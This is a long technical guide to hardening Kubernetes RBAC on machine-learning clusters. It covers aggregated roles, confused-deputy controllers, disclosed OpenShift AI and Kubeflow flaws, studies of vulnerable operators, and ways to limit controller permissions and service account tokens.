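- apiGroups: ["trainer.kubeflow.org"]
  resources: ["trainjobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "delete"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
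kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: vision-trainers
  namespace: vision
subjects:
- kind: Group
  name: vision-trainers
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
roleRef:
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: training-user
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

The administrator should create the new bindings before removing the aggregation label, or running projects will lose access. Nobody can change which role an existing binding grants, so switching a team from `edit` to a narrower role means deleting the old binding and creating another. If an operator manages the role or binding, the administrator has to make the change in the operator's settings where these allow it, because the operator may undo a direct change within seconds. On recent versions of GKE, an administrator can also use a cluster setting to disable all non-default bindings to the broad groups.

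Administrators should repeat the review after every upgrade and every new extension. An upgrade can add types and labelled roles, and it can also leave an old permission in place. Because of a security flaw, Kubernetes 1.22 stopped giving editors write access to EndpointSlices, the objects that record where a service's traffic goes, but only in new clusters. A cluster created on 1.21 and upgraded since then still grants that access unless an administrator removed it, so two clusters on the same version can have different `edit` roles. Saving the results of each review makes the next one much faster, since the reviewer only has to explain the differences.

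### An example with twelve teams

Suppose a research institute runs one cluster with 12 team namespaces. Each team has five people with the `edit` role, and each namespace has a notebook service account with the same role. Ten notebooks are open in every namespace.

An administrator installs a training operator whose package contains one ClusterRole with the aggregation label. All 60 editors and the 12 service accounts can now create training jobs, although the administrator has not created or changed any bindings. Any program in the 120 notebook pods, including a malicious Python package that one researcher installed by mistake, can use those service accounts' tokens.

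The review shows that only four teams train models, and that three people in each team submit jobs. The administrator creates four bindings to `training-user`, which cover these 12 people, and removes the label. The notebook accounts lose the permission everywhere, so the four teams have to submit jobs under their own logins or ask for a separate account. These changes cut the number of people who can create training jobs from 60 to 12, and the number of notebook pods that can do so from 120 to zero.

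All 60 people still have `edit`, however, so they can still create ordinary pods and read their team's Secrets. The change protects the cluster from flaws in the training operator but does not strengthen the weak boundaries within each namespace. To strengthen them, the institute would have to replace `edit` with narrower roles, starting with the notebook accounts, which rarely need to write most types of object. Some researchers could work with only `training-user` and `view`, but their new limits would hold only if the training operator refused pod settings that they could not have used themselves.

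## Checking what a controller does with a custom resource

RBAC cannot control what an operator does with the objects it reads, so a reviewer has to find out how each controller uses the fields that users can write.

### Why a controller does not know who asked

Suppose a model-serving operator defines a custom resource with a field for the Secret that holds a download key, and the field accepts a namespace as well as a name. Ines creates one of these objects in `vision` but names a Secret in `speech`, another team's namespace. The API server stores the object because Ines may create objects of this type in `vision`. The controller then requests the Secret. Because the controller serves every team, its service account may read Secrets in `speech`, so the API server allows the request. Both decisions are correct, but nothing has checked whether Ines may read that Secret, which makes the controller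 a confused deputy.

Most controllers cannot make that check because they work from stored objects, sometimes long after the request, and those objects do not reliably identify the requester. While handling a request, the API server passes the requester's username and groups to admission webhooks and can write them to the audit log, but it does not store them in the object. The object does record which program last set each field, but the program supplies that name itself, so the name cannot be used to verify the user. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of Kubernetes and plan to build a way for operators to verify the requester.

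Kubernetes' built-in controllers prevent much of the problem by restricting what an object can refer to. A pod, for example, can use only the Secrets in its own namespace. Many developers dislike this rule because a key shared by ten teams needs ten copies. Some operators accept references to other namespaces to spare users the copying.

Chen and colleagues argue that these flaws remain even when an operator has only the minimum permissions it needs. That is true of an operator that has to read Secrets for thirty teams. But if an operator serves one team and its role is limited to that team's namespace, the API server will refuse its request for another team's Secret.

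An attacker may not need to steal a login. Red Hat's Developer Sandbox gives each subscriber a namespace on a shared cluster with operators installed, and Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could subscribe to such a service.

### References into other namespaces

OpenShift AI's model controller had nearly the same flaw as the example. The controller supports NIM, NVIDIA's packaged model servers, and users give it an NVIDIA API key by creating an `Account` object that names a Secret. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-16456* (2026), the controller took the Secret's namespace from the object without validating it. A user who could create an `Account` could therefore get API keys and cloud credentials from other namespaces.

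Red Hat's *Bug 2503159* (2026) explains why nothing stopped this. The operator's admission webhook only prevented users from creating a second `Account` in the same namespace, and it did not check updates. The controller's ClusterRole let it read Secrets throughout the cluster. The controller improperly read the key, then leaked it by writing it into a new Secret in the requester's own namespace, so a reviewer should trace where a controller writes the data it reads.

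The controller's cache limited the damage because it held only Secrets labeled as managed by OpenShift AI. However, NVIDIA keys and cloud storage credentials usually carry that label, so this mostly protected less valuable Secrets.

Project Glasswing, an automated audit that Red Hat ran with Anthropic's Mythos model, found the flaw. Red Hat received the report on 16 June 2026 and published it on 10 August with a score of 6.5. On 21 July, while Red Hat was preparing its fixes in private, Open Data Hub's public source code still contained the flaw. Organisations that run the open-source version should check their installed code, because the product's version numbers don't apply to it.

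The same mistake occurs outside machine learning. MARIN3R, an operator that configures network proxies, let users who could create one of its certificate objects indirectly read Secrets in other namespaces, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-64171*. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, ERNW (2026) demonstrated attacks on Kubeflow, Istio and the network proxy Traefik that broke the isolation between namespaces. With one attack it had discovered, the firm gained administrator rights over a whole cluster.

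### Changes to cluster-wide objects

Some applications need cluster-wide permissions, and an operator may grant them automatically. For example, when a user creates an `App` object in the `vision` namespace, the operator's controller creates a ClusterRoleBinding for a service account in that namespace. Anyone who can run a pod under that account then has the cluster-wide permissions too.

Kubernetes' rule against granting permissions one does not hold gives no protection here, because the API server checks the controller's permissions rather than the user's.

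This flaw lets a user with rights in one namespace create an object that affects all of them. It is harder to spot than a reference to another team's Secret because the object can look harmless. It may contain only a name, and it is in the namespace where the user is allowed to work. Stricter validation of its fields would not help.

Other cluster-scoped objects carry different risks. If a controller lets users influence a node's settings, those users could affect every team with pods on that node. A controller that only checks whether a namespace exists reveals little.

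### Pod settings and service accounts passed through unchecked

A controller can also do harm within the user's namespace by starting a pod that the user could not have started. The `TrainJob` flaw in OpenShift AI, CVE-2026-18951, allowed this. Two similar flaws became public in the same month in Data Science Pipelines, Red Hat's version of Kubeflow Pipelines. Its users send requests to a pipelines server, which creates a `Workflow` object for each run. `Workflow` is a custom resource of Argo Workflows, the open-source engine that starts the pods.

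A user who requests a run can name the service account for its pods. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18620*, the pipelines server did not check whether the user was allowed to use that account. A restricted user could choose a more powerful one, then read Secrets and run commands in other users' pods. The server should have sent the API server a *SubjectAccessReview*, a request to check whether a user may perform a particular action. Unlike most controllers, the pipelines server deals with users directly, so it could have made this check even though Kubernetes does not store the requester's name.

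The flaw makes little difference to people who can create pods, since they can already use any service account in the namespace. It matters for users whom an administrator has limited to running pipelines. Red Hat scored it 7.1 and recommends an allow-list of service accounts, which could contain only the default, `pipeline-runner`. If it does, teams whose steps need different permissions have to ask for another account, or the administrator has to give `pipeline-runner` more permissions than most steps need.

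The other pipelines flaw arose because the older V1 route was still active alongside the newer v2 compiler. The v2 compiler applies security settings to the workflows it produces, but the V1 route accepted Argo workflows without those settings. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18621*, a namespace editor could use the V1 route to make the pipelines server create privileged pods and so gain root access to the node.

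This worked only in namespaces set up for GPU operators or with permissive Security Context Constraints, OpenShift's rules about what a pod may do. That restriction gives little protection on machine-learning clusters, where GPU operators are common. The score of 7.6 looks low because it is based on a low impact on integrity and availability, although the description includes full control of the node.

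Red Hat's workaround is to enforce Kubernetes' `restricted` security standard in the project namespaces and ensure that `pipeline-runner` has no permissive constraint. Both measures apply to the finished pods, so they work whichever route a request takes.

A controller can also pass on values other than pod settings. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-18617* describes a flaw in the operator that installs Data Science Pipelines. The operator accepted extra database connection settings from a custom resource without checking them, which a reviewer looking only for namespaces and pod settings would have missed. A namespace editor could use those settings to obtain files from the operator's pod, including its service account token, and become cluster administrator.

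Red Hat has fixed that flaw, although TridentStack lists no fix. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:53261*, for version 2.25.10, and *RHSA-2026:53262*, for version 3.4.3, both include the fix, along with fixes for the model controller flaw and the two pipelines flaws. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:53263* (2026) announced the update for the 3.3 line, version 3.3.6, on the same day. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18620* (2026) confirms that 3.3.6 fixes the service account flaw, and MITRE's entry for the model controller flaw also lists that version.

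Web interfaces need the same review as controllers. stack.watch's *Red Hat OpenShift AI odh-dashboard* describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-86332, in which the dashboard's backend read Secrets without checking the user's authorisation.

### Objects that crash a controller

A user can also crash a controller with an object that contains an unexpected value. Kubernetes restarts the controller, but the object is still in the cluster's database, so the controller reads it and crashes again. One object in `vision` could stop every team's training jobs until somebody deletes it.

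*Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) lists this threat for Trainer, Notebooks and the Spark Operator, which runs data-processing jobs. Developers can limit the damage by handling errors separately for each object, so that the controller skips a bad object and continues. This does not cover every failure. For example, a program written in Go, the language of most operators, cannot recover from a stack overflow.

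Fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, is a good way to find such crashes. The two auditors set it up for Katib, Pipelines, the Spark Operator and Kubeflow's catalogue of trained models, Model Registry. It found three crashes in third-party code that Model Registry uses. The auditors classed these as ordinary bugs because the input came from a trusted source. The tests mainly covered complex processing routines, and the auditors suggested extending them to the controllers.

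### The 2025 Kubeflow audit

In August and September 2025, the security firm Ada Logics audited six Kubeflow projects: Pipelines, Katib, Trainer, Notebooks, Model Registry and the Spark Operator. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, paid for the work. The audit included fuzz testing, a threat model, a manual code review, and an assessment of how each project builds and tests its software.

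The threat model, the most useful part for a cluster's administrator, gives ordinary cluster users a low level of trust because an employee may turn against a colleague or the employer. A controller must therefore treat the objects these users write as untrusted input and validate every value before using it. Korczynski and Korczynski consider the cluster user the main threat to Trainer, and warn that such a user could trick the controller into starting workloads with excessive permissions or interfere with other teams' jobs. For the Spark Operator, they add that a job's specification might use service accounts beyond its intended scope.

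The audit produced 14 findings: three critical, seven moderate, two low and two informational. Two of the critical findings concern the automated build systems of Pipelines and Trainer, so they threaten the software's supply chain more than a running cluster. In the third, Katib's web interface and the Notebooks backend took the user's name from a request header without verifying it. Anyone who could send requests directly to these services could impersonate another user. Katib then checked the named user's permissions with the API server, but that check does not protect against a false name. The auditors found this late and ran out of time to assess it fully. They rated it critical so that the Kubeflow team would follow it up, and expected that the rating might change.

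In another type of confused-deputy problem, which the audit rated moderate, a user with permission to create pipelines could make the pipelines server send a web request to any address, including services the user cannot reach. This attack uses the server's network access rather than its Kubernetes permissions. The audit also found missing network policies.

None of the 14 findings describes a controller that follows a reference into another namespace or starts a privileged pod for a user, even though the threat model predicts both. This is only weak evidence that the controllers were sound, because two people had less than two months to audit six projects, and Red Hat disclosed the `TrainJob` flaw in its version of Trainer eleven months later. An administrator can use the audit to decide what to look for, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the controllers are secure.

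### How common these flaws are

*Breaking the Bulkhead*, a study by Chen and colleagues, is the only large count of such flaws in operators. The researchers searched GitHub for Kubernetes operators written in Go and discarded those that would not compile, leaving 2,268. They analysed the source code using about 1,500 lines of rules in CodeQL, a tool for querying code as if it were a database.

The analysis first identified every type of object an operator uses and whether that type is namespaced. It then traced values from objects that a namespace user can write to the places where the operator uses them. If such a value could decide the namespace of another object, the analysis flagged an insecure reference, unless that namespace was the one containing the user's object, where the attacker already has access. It also flagged any operator in which a value from a user's object could flow into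 a cluster-scoped object.

The analysis flagged 143 operators only for references into other namespaces, 122 only for cluster-scoped objects, and 52 for both. That makes 317 operators, or 13.98%, slightly less than the paper's "over 14%". The table shows the most common operations that a user might be able to trigger.

| Operation | Kind of flaw | Operators flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Read a Secret | Reference into another namespace | 97 |
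| Read a ConfigMap, which holds settings | Reference into another namespace | 25 |
| Read a Deployment, which describes a running application | Reference into another namespace | 25 |
| Create a Secret | Reference into another namespace | 21 |
| Update a Secret | Reference into another namespace | 19 |
| Read a Namespace object | Cluster-scoped object | 51 |
| Create a ClusterRoleBinding | Cluster-scoped object | 33 |
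| Create a Namespace | Cluster-scoped object | 30 |
| Create a ClusterRole | Cluster-scoped object | 23 |

The 97 operators that read Secrets and the 33 that create cluster-wide bindings are the most worrying. Reading a Namespace object usually reveals little, so the total of 317 includes both serious and minor flaws.

Chen and colleagues call these operators "potentially vulnerable". Their analysis shows that a value can travel from a user's object to a sensitive operation. To exploit this, an attacker also needs a cluster with the operator installed, permission to create the right type of object, and a controller whose role allows the operation. An admission rule may still block the value. If the target is a Secret, the operator must also disclose its contents or use them in a way that benefits the attacker. GitHub contains many abandoned and experimental projects, so the share of potentially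 vulnerable operators among those that organisations run could be higher or lower.

The count also covers only Go code and excludes pod settings and service account names that an operator passes through within one namespace, so it would not include the two pipelines flaws. Nobody has published a comparable figure for flaws of that kind, although they may be just as important on a machine-learning platform.

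The number of confirmed flaws is much smaller. An early version of the paper reported seven confirmations and six CVEs, and withheld its case study because of embargoes. The version for NDSS 2026, a security conference, reports eight confirmations and seven CVEs, and names Red Hat and NVIDIA among the affected vendors. These numbers do not give an error rate for the other operators, because a developer who has not confirmed a report may not have answered it. The early version did not estimate how many of its warnings were false. The NDSS version carries the conference's badge for reproduced results, which supports the counts but does not show that the flagged operators are exploitable.

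### A reviewer's checklist

The review should start with the custom resources that ordinary users can create or change. For each type, the reviewer needs answers to these questions:

1. Which fields refer to another object, and do any of them accept a namespace?
2. If the controller reads a Secret, where do the contents go? Look for copies in the user's namespace, log messages, status fields and connections to addresses that the user chose.
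3. Does the controller create or change anything cluster-scoped in response to an object that belongs to one namespace?
4. Which pod settings can the user choose, including the service account, and could the same user create such a pod directly?
5. Does the controller pass text from the object to another program, for example as a file path, web address or database setting?
6. Do the same checks apply to updates, older API versions and any separate web interface?
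7. What happens if a field is missing, very long or deeply nested?

An administrator can partly check what a controller does with a custom resource without reading the controller's source code. The commands below change nothing in the cluster. They list the fields of a `TrainJob` and test whether a controller can read another team's Secrets.

```sh
# Fields that a user can set
kubectl explain trainjobs --recursive

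# Can this controller read Secrets in "speech"?
# Replace NAMESPACE and ACCOUNT with the controller's own.
kubectl auth can-i get secrets --namespace speech \
  --as system:serviceaccount:NAMESPACE:ACCOUNT
```

A namespace field in the first list combined with a "yes" from the second command is a reason to read the code or ask the vendor. The controller may still be safe, because it may check the reference before following it. A resource without such a field can also be unsafe, as the `App` example shows. Chen and colleagues promised to publish their analysis rules, which would help organisations that write their own operators in Go.

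### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to let objects refer only to others in the same namespace. A developer can build this into the schema by leaving out the namespace field:

```yaml
# Part of a custom resource definition
secretRef:
  type: object
  required: ["name"]
  properties:
    name:
      type: string
      maxLength: 253
```

By default, the API server removes fields that the schema does not define, so a namespace field that a user adds never reaches the controller. The controller must then look for the Secret in the object's own namespace. This requires the copying that developers wanted to avoid. If ten teams share a key, someone has to replace ten copies when it changes. A tool can synchronise the copies, but it is itself a controller with access to many teams' Secrets. Removing the namespace field from an existing operator also breaks every object that relies on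 it.

Where teams do need to share, the owner of the target namespace can consent by creating a `ReferenceGrant`. This object comes from the Gateway API, the Kubernetes project's newer set of types for routing traffic. The `speech` team would create one in its own namespace to specify which type of object in `vision` may refer to which of its Secrets. The controller must check for the grant before following a reference, and stop using the Secret if the team withdraws the grant. Sharing then requires action from both teams, and the consent covers everyone in `vision` who can create that type of object, not just Ines.

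When a custom resource has cluster-wide effects, Chen and colleagues recommend making the resource itself cluster-scoped. A user then needs a cluster-wide permission to create it, so the RBAC permission matches what the object can do. However, researchers have to ask an administrator for each one. One possible compromise, based on Trainer's runtimes, is to let users choose from templates that administrators have written. This works only if the user's object can't override the settings that the template is meant to enforce.

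Schemas can also restrict values. A developer can replace a free-form pod template with a short list of permitted settings, limit the length of text, and reject unknown options. These restrictions would have helped with the database settings in the pipelines operator, and they keep out some of the objects that crash controllers. However, users will eventually need a setting that is not on the list and have to wait for a new release. Administrators who tighten the schema of somebody else's operator may lose the change at the next upgrade, so a separate admission rule is usually better.

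The most precise fix is to check the requester's own rights. The best time is during admission, while the API server still knows who sent the request. A webhook can take the username and groups from the request and submit a review like this one:

```yaml
apiVersion: authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: SubjectAccessReview
spec:
  user: ines
  groups: ["vision-trainers"]
  resourceAttributes:
    namespace: speech
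    verb: get
    resource: secrets
    name: dataset-key
```

The API server would report that Ines may not read this Secret, so the webhook would reject her object. Users with access to both namespaces could still share Secrets between them without extra steps. The check also has to cover updates, or Ines could create a harmless object and change the reference afterwards.

This approach works poorly with chains of controllers. If Katib creates a `TrainJob` for one of Ines's experiments, the requester is Katib's service account, which probably has more rights than she does, so the developer would have to check the original `Experiment` too. Permissions also change. If Ines moves to another team, an object she created last year keeps working unless something repeats the check.

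A controller can instead make its requests under a service account from the user's namespace, so that the API server applies that account's permissions each time. This handles later changes well, but an administrator has to set up an account for every team. The controller also needs permission to act as those accounts, and anyone who compromised the controller would gain that permission.

Administrators often cannot make any of these code changes to somebody else's operator. They can still restrict who may create its custom resources, as Chen and colleagues advise, and block dangerous fields at admission. If they do not trust the operator with every team's data, they can also run a separate copy for each team, with a role limited to that team's namespace. Separate copies require more maintenance, so they are easiest to justify for operators that read Secrets and serve only a few teams.

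## Limiting the permissions and tokens of controllers

A controller that has passed review may still contain a flaw. What an attacker can gain by exploiting it depends on the permissions of the controller's service account and on how easily the attacker can steal that account's token. An administrator can often reduce both without changing the controller's code.

### Permissions that lead to control of a cluster

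The permissions in the table deserve attention first, especially where a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the whole cluster.

| Permission | Why it matters | A narrower grant |
|---|---|---|
| Write roles and bindings | The holder can pass its own permissions to other accounts and so keep access after losing the first one | Creating RoleBindings in chosen namespaces |
| `escalate` | The holder can add permissions to a role that it does not have itself | Rarely justified |
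| `bind` | The holder can grant a role more powerful than its own, including administrator | `bind` on one named role |
| `impersonate` | The holder can make requests as another user or group, including groups that bypass RBAC | Named accounts only |
| Read Secrets | Secrets hold credentials for other systems and sometimes service account tokens | `get` on named Secrets in one namespace |
| Run commands in pods (`pods/exec`) | The commands can use the token and files of the pod they run in | Rarely justified |
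| Issue tokens (`create` on `serviceaccounts/token`) | The holder can obtain a valid token for another service account | Named service accounts only |
| Create pods, or objects that lead to pods | The new pod can use any service account in its namespace | Chosen namespaces |

Permission to list Secrets is as powerful as permission to read them one by one, because the list includes their values. Google Cloud also warns that permission to create storage volumes can expose a node's files, and that permission to create certificate requests can lead to a new identity. *Understanding role-based access control in Kubernetes* (Whalen, 2022) recommends scrutinizing wildcards as closely as `bind`, `escalate` and `impersonate`. A wildcard in a role's list of verbs includes all three, so a reviewer who searches only for their names will miss grants made through a wildcard.

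Permission to create ClusterRoleBindings is not enough on its own for an operator to make itself administrator, because the API server refuses a binding that grants permissions the operator lacks, unless it also has `bind`. Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) overstates the danger of this permission when it concludes that the operator in its example could use it to become administrator. But that operator can also read every Secret in the cluster, and one of those may well hold an administrator's credential. It makes more sense to judge a role by all its permissions together than to dismiss a warning because one step in it would fail.

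### Three flaws in OpenShift AI

In 2026 Red Hat disclosed two flaws in which components of OpenShift AI had far more access than they needed, and one in which a component exposed its token. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed each flaw within a day of publication and recorded no known exploitation.

| Flaw | Component | Score | Red Hat's label | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
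| CVE-2026-18608 | Pipelines operator | 8.7 | Important | 2.25.10, 3.3.6, 3.4.3 |
| CVE-2026-15218 | Two model-serving components | 7.9 | Moderate | Updated images for 3.4 |
| CVE-2026-5483 | Dashboard | 8.5 (NVD: 9.9) | Important | 2.16.4, 2.25.4, 3.3.1, and an update for 3.2 |

The operator that installs Data Science Pipelines had permission to run commands in every pod in the cluster and to manage ClusterRoles and their bindings. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2510296 (CVE-2026-18608)* (2026), the operator never runs commands in pods. The permission to do so came from the original Kubeflow rules for a different program, the workflow controller, and Red Hat's version gave it to the operator for the whole cluster.

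To exploit the excess permissions, an attacker first had to compromise the operator's pod or steal its token, so the flaw was scored as requiring high privileges. However, a namespace editor could steal that token through the database settings flaw in the same operator, then use its excess permissions to take control of the cluster. Red Hat fixed both flaws in the same releases.

For administrators who cannot update yet, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18608* (2026) recommends trimming the ClusterRole to a list of required types, but warns that careless trimming could break the operator. The list still includes Secrets, roles and role bindings, so the operator would remain a valuable target. The CVE record is a better guide to the flaw's status than the bug tracker, which marks it as new and shows an older score of 8.2.

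OpenShift AI's models-as-a-service feature has two components, `maas-api` and `maas-controller`. Red Hat's *Bug 2498426 (CVE-2026-15218)* (2026) reports that both could issue a token for any service account in any namespace. The controller could also read every Secret and create ClusterRoleBindings. Anyone who could create a pod in the components' namespace could run it under either component's service account and use these permissions without exploiting a programming error.

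Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15218* (2026) lists fixed images of both components for OpenShift AI 3.4. Judging by the version numbers, which are timestamps, the fixed `maas-api` image dates from August and the fixed `maas-controller` image from October. A cluster last updated in September therefore probably still runs the unfixed `maas-controller`, the more dangerous of the two. For the open-source project, the record lists a fix only for `maas-api`.

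Red Hat's records conflict on whether outsiders could misuse the permission to issue tokens. The bug report, based on the project's source code in July, found no way for a caller to make either component issue one. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-14450* describes a separate flaw that let any pod forge the headers identifying a user to `maas-api`, and lists tokens for other tenants' namespaces among the consequences. The product may have contained older code than the audit examined. Administrators should install the fixes for both flaws. Version 3.4.3 includes the fix for the forged headers.

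In CVE-2026-5483, the dashboard's backend returned too much data, including its own service account token, in response to a request about NVIDIA model servers. According to Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:7403* (2026), the attacker had to be logged in to the dashboard, and the Secret that the request concerned had to exist. From version 2.25, the cluster also had to contain an NVIDIA `Account` object.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-5483* (2026) shows that Red Hat and NVD disagree only about how complex the attack is. Red Hat's lower score makes sense for clusters in general, but a cluster that serves NVIDIA's packaged models probably meets the conditions for the attack, so its administrator should use NVD's score of 9.9. The workaround is to remove the NVIDIA integration.

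### How common excessive permissions are

In *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) scanned all 153 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and found potential risks from excessive permissions in 51. They found similar risks in the managed Kubernetes services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba. The work led to eight CVEs.

An attacker who controls one node can use the tokens on it to attack the rest of the cluster. These usually include the tokens of several system components, because each runs a pod on the node. In KubeVirt, the component on each node had permission to modify every other node. An attacker could use this to make KubeVirt's central operator move to the compromised node, then use the operator's permission to read every Secret. KubeVirt needed neither permission for its normal work, since the operator needed only a few Secrets in its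 own namespace.

*EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) considers control of a whole node hard to achieve and assumes that the attacker has compromised only a pod. The tool analyses the programs in each pod to find what access they need, then compares this with what the installation files request. Across 108 applications, it found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods from 50 of the applications. Its precision was 94.6%, so about one warning in nineteen was wrong. Precision does not measure how many excess permissions the tool missed.

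The second study's higher share, 46%, does not show that the problem grew, because the two studies looked for different permissions and assumed different attackers. Neither focused on machine-learning software, but the flaws in OpenShift AI follow the same pattern.

### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

An administrator can do a simpler version of this comparison for each controller with the command below, which lists what the controller's account is allowed to do in one namespace. A namespace where the controller has no work is a good one to check, because the controller should have few permissions there.

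```sh
# What may this controller do in "speech"?
# Replace NAMESPACE and ACCOUNT with the controller's own.
kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace speech \
  --as system:serviceaccount:NAMESPACE:ACCOUNT
```

The API server's audit log shows which permissions the controller has used. The audit2rbac tool can turn this log into a minimal role. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) presents another tool, which works from the last use of each permission.

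Logs show only the permissions a controller used while logging was on, so they can miss permissions it needs only when a job fails, when a certificate expires or during an upgrade. It is safer to test these cases on a test cluster before removing permissions, and to keep the old role ready to restore. Logs from a cluster that may already contain an intruder are unsuitable for deciding which permissions to keep, because the intruder's requests could be mistaken for ones the controller needs.

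Automated checks of installation files can catch excess permissions before anyone installs a controller, but checking each file separately misses risks that depend on how the files combine. A ClusterRole may be harmless when nobody has it but dangerous when a ClusterRoleBinding grants it to a web service. Red Hat's kube-chainsaw follows the connections from a workload to its service account, the account's bindings and their roles, and rates each role by how widely a binding grants it. The tool can't fully evaluate aggregated roles from files, because their content depends on what else the cluster contains, so administrators should scan the running cluster too.

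Some warnings will be about permissions that the controller needs. For these, kube-chainsaw lets a reviewer record an exception with a written reason, which stays visible in later reports so that the next reviewer can check whether it still applies.

The administrator should start by removing the permissions in the table above, and should not change Kubernetes' own system roles. As with users' roles, an operator that manages the ClusterRole may restore removed permissions. It is also worth checking the role in the cluster after a vendor's update, because the permissions are stored there and not in the container image.

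### Separating watching from writing

Many controllers have to notice new objects in every namespace but need to create things in only a few. RBAC can grant these permissions separately. In this example, a model-serving operator may read its own type of custom resource everywhere:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: serving-watch   # grant with a ClusterRoleBinding
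rules:
- apiGroups: ["serving.example.org"]
  resources: ["models"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: serving-write   # grant with a RoleBinding per namespace
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "update", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["secrets"]
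  resourceNames: ["model-store-key"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

If only `vision` and `speech` serve models, the administrator creates RoleBindings to `serving-write` in those two namespaces. A compromised operator then can't change anything in the other teams' namespaces or in those of the cluster's own components. The operator could still use its access to `speech` on behalf of somebody in `vision`, so it has to check references between the two namespaces.

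The arrangement adds some work because each new team needs another binding. Some operators also fail without permission to list Deployments or Secrets across the whole cluster. The administrator should look for a setting that limits the operator to chosen namespaces before changing its role.

Operators that create roles for other accounts are harder to restrict, because they normally have to hold every permission they hand out. An administrator can avoid this by writing the role in advance and letting the operator grant only that one:

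```yaml
# Part of the operator's ClusterRole
- apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["clusterroles"]
  resourceNames: ["pipeline-step"]
  verbs: ["bind"]
```

The operator also needs permission to create RoleBindings, but it should not be able to edit `pipeline-step` itself.

Each component should have its own service account, so that a web interface does not share the permissions of the controller behind it. Powerful controllers, such as OpenShift AI's model-serving components, should also run in a namespace where ordinary users and workloads cannot create pods.

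### A worked example: NVIDIA's AIPerf

NVIDIA's *RBAC and Security* documents this kind of split for AIPerf, a tool that measures the performance of model servers. A user creates an `AIPerfJob`, and the operator then creates a JobSet whose pods send test queries to the server. NVIDIA gives a reason for every permission in the operator's role, which makes the role easier to review.

| | Operator | Benchmark pods |
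|---|---|---|
| Where the permissions apply | The whole cluster | One namespace, apart from an optional right to read pods elsewhere |
| Objects it can create | JobSets, ConfigMaps, services, service accounts, roles, role bindings and a few others | None |
| Objects it can change | Several types, including JobSets and ConfigMaps | `AIPerfJob` objects and JobSets |
| Secrets it can read through the API server | Any Secret whose name it knows | None |

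Benchmark pods could once create JobSets, but NVIDIA removed the permission because a compromised pod could have used it to run any container under the benchmark account. The pods didn't need it, because the operator creates the JobSets and Kubernetes delivers the settings for each run as files. An automated test now fails if a developer gives the pods any write permission other than `patch`. A second test fails if the role in the installation package grants more than the role the operator creates for each job.

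According to NVIDIA, a compromised pod could report false progress for its own job and read most objects in the namespace, but could not affect other jobs. The last claim seems too optimistic, because the example role is not restricted to named objects. It therefore allows patches to every `AIPerfJob` and JobSet in the namespace, and RBAC does not limit which fields a patch can change. AIPerf's code checks that it is updating the right job, but an attacker inside the pod could bypass that code. Other validation may still reject some changes. Naming the job in each per-job role would help, provided the broader role from the installation package no longer applied to the same account. In the meantime, giving each team its own namespace, as NVIDIA advises, limits the damage.

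By default, the benchmark pods use the namespace's default service account, so unrelated pods may receive the same permissions. NVIDIA recommends creating a dedicated account and naming it in the `AIPerfJob`.

The operator can still create JobSets in any namespace, so whoever controls it can start pods under other teams' service accounts. The split therefore protects the cluster mainly from the benchmark pods, which are more numerous and exchange data with the servers they test.

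Administrators can create the operator's role themselves after a security review and tell the installer not to create one. They can't remove permissions from it freely, because the operator must be able to create a role and a binding for each job before the job can start. The operator doesn't need `bind` or `escalate` because its own ClusterRole already includes every permission in those per-job roles.

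### Handling tokens

Most model servers never call the API server, so their pods don't need the service account token that Kubernetes mounts by default. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or the pod prevents the automatic mount. If both specify the field, the pod's setting takes precedence.

Some pods need a token only to identify themselves to another service. The pod below receives one for a service called `artifact-store`:

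```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: result-uploader
  namespace: vision
spec:
  serviceAccountName: result-uploader
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: uploader
    image: registry.example.org/uploader:1.4
    volumeMounts:
    - name: store-token
      mountPath: /var/run/secrets/store
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: store-token
    projected:
      sources:
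      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
          audience: artifact-store
          expirationSeconds: 900
```

A token's *audience* is the service that should accept it. The API server is not the audience for this token and rejects it, so a thief could not use the token to read or change the cluster. A thief could still use a token meant for another service to access `artifact-store`, unless `artifact-store` also rejects tokens with the wrong audience. If the pod had several containers, only those that mount the volume would receive the token.

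The token lasts 15 minutes, and Kubernetes replaces it before it expires. The minimum lifetime Kubernetes allows is 10 minutes. A short lifetime limits how long a token can be used after it leaks into a log or web response. It does little against an intruder who is still in the pod and can read each replacement.

Kubernetes renews automatically mounted tokens about once an hour, but by default the API server accepts an old one for up to a year, to avoid breaking programs that read the file only once. A token with an explicit lifetime, like the one above, has no such extension. The API server stops accepting either kind after its pod is deleted, so replacing the pod is a quick way to revoke a leaked token. However, an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry date will still accept the token until it expires.

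Older clusters may also contain tokens that never expire. Before version 1.24, Kubernetes automatically created a Secret with such a token for each service account, and some installers still create them. An administrator can find these Secrets by their type, `kubernetes.io/service-account-token`, and delete those that no program uses. Deleting them also makes permission to read Secrets less dangerous, because it exposes fewer tokens.

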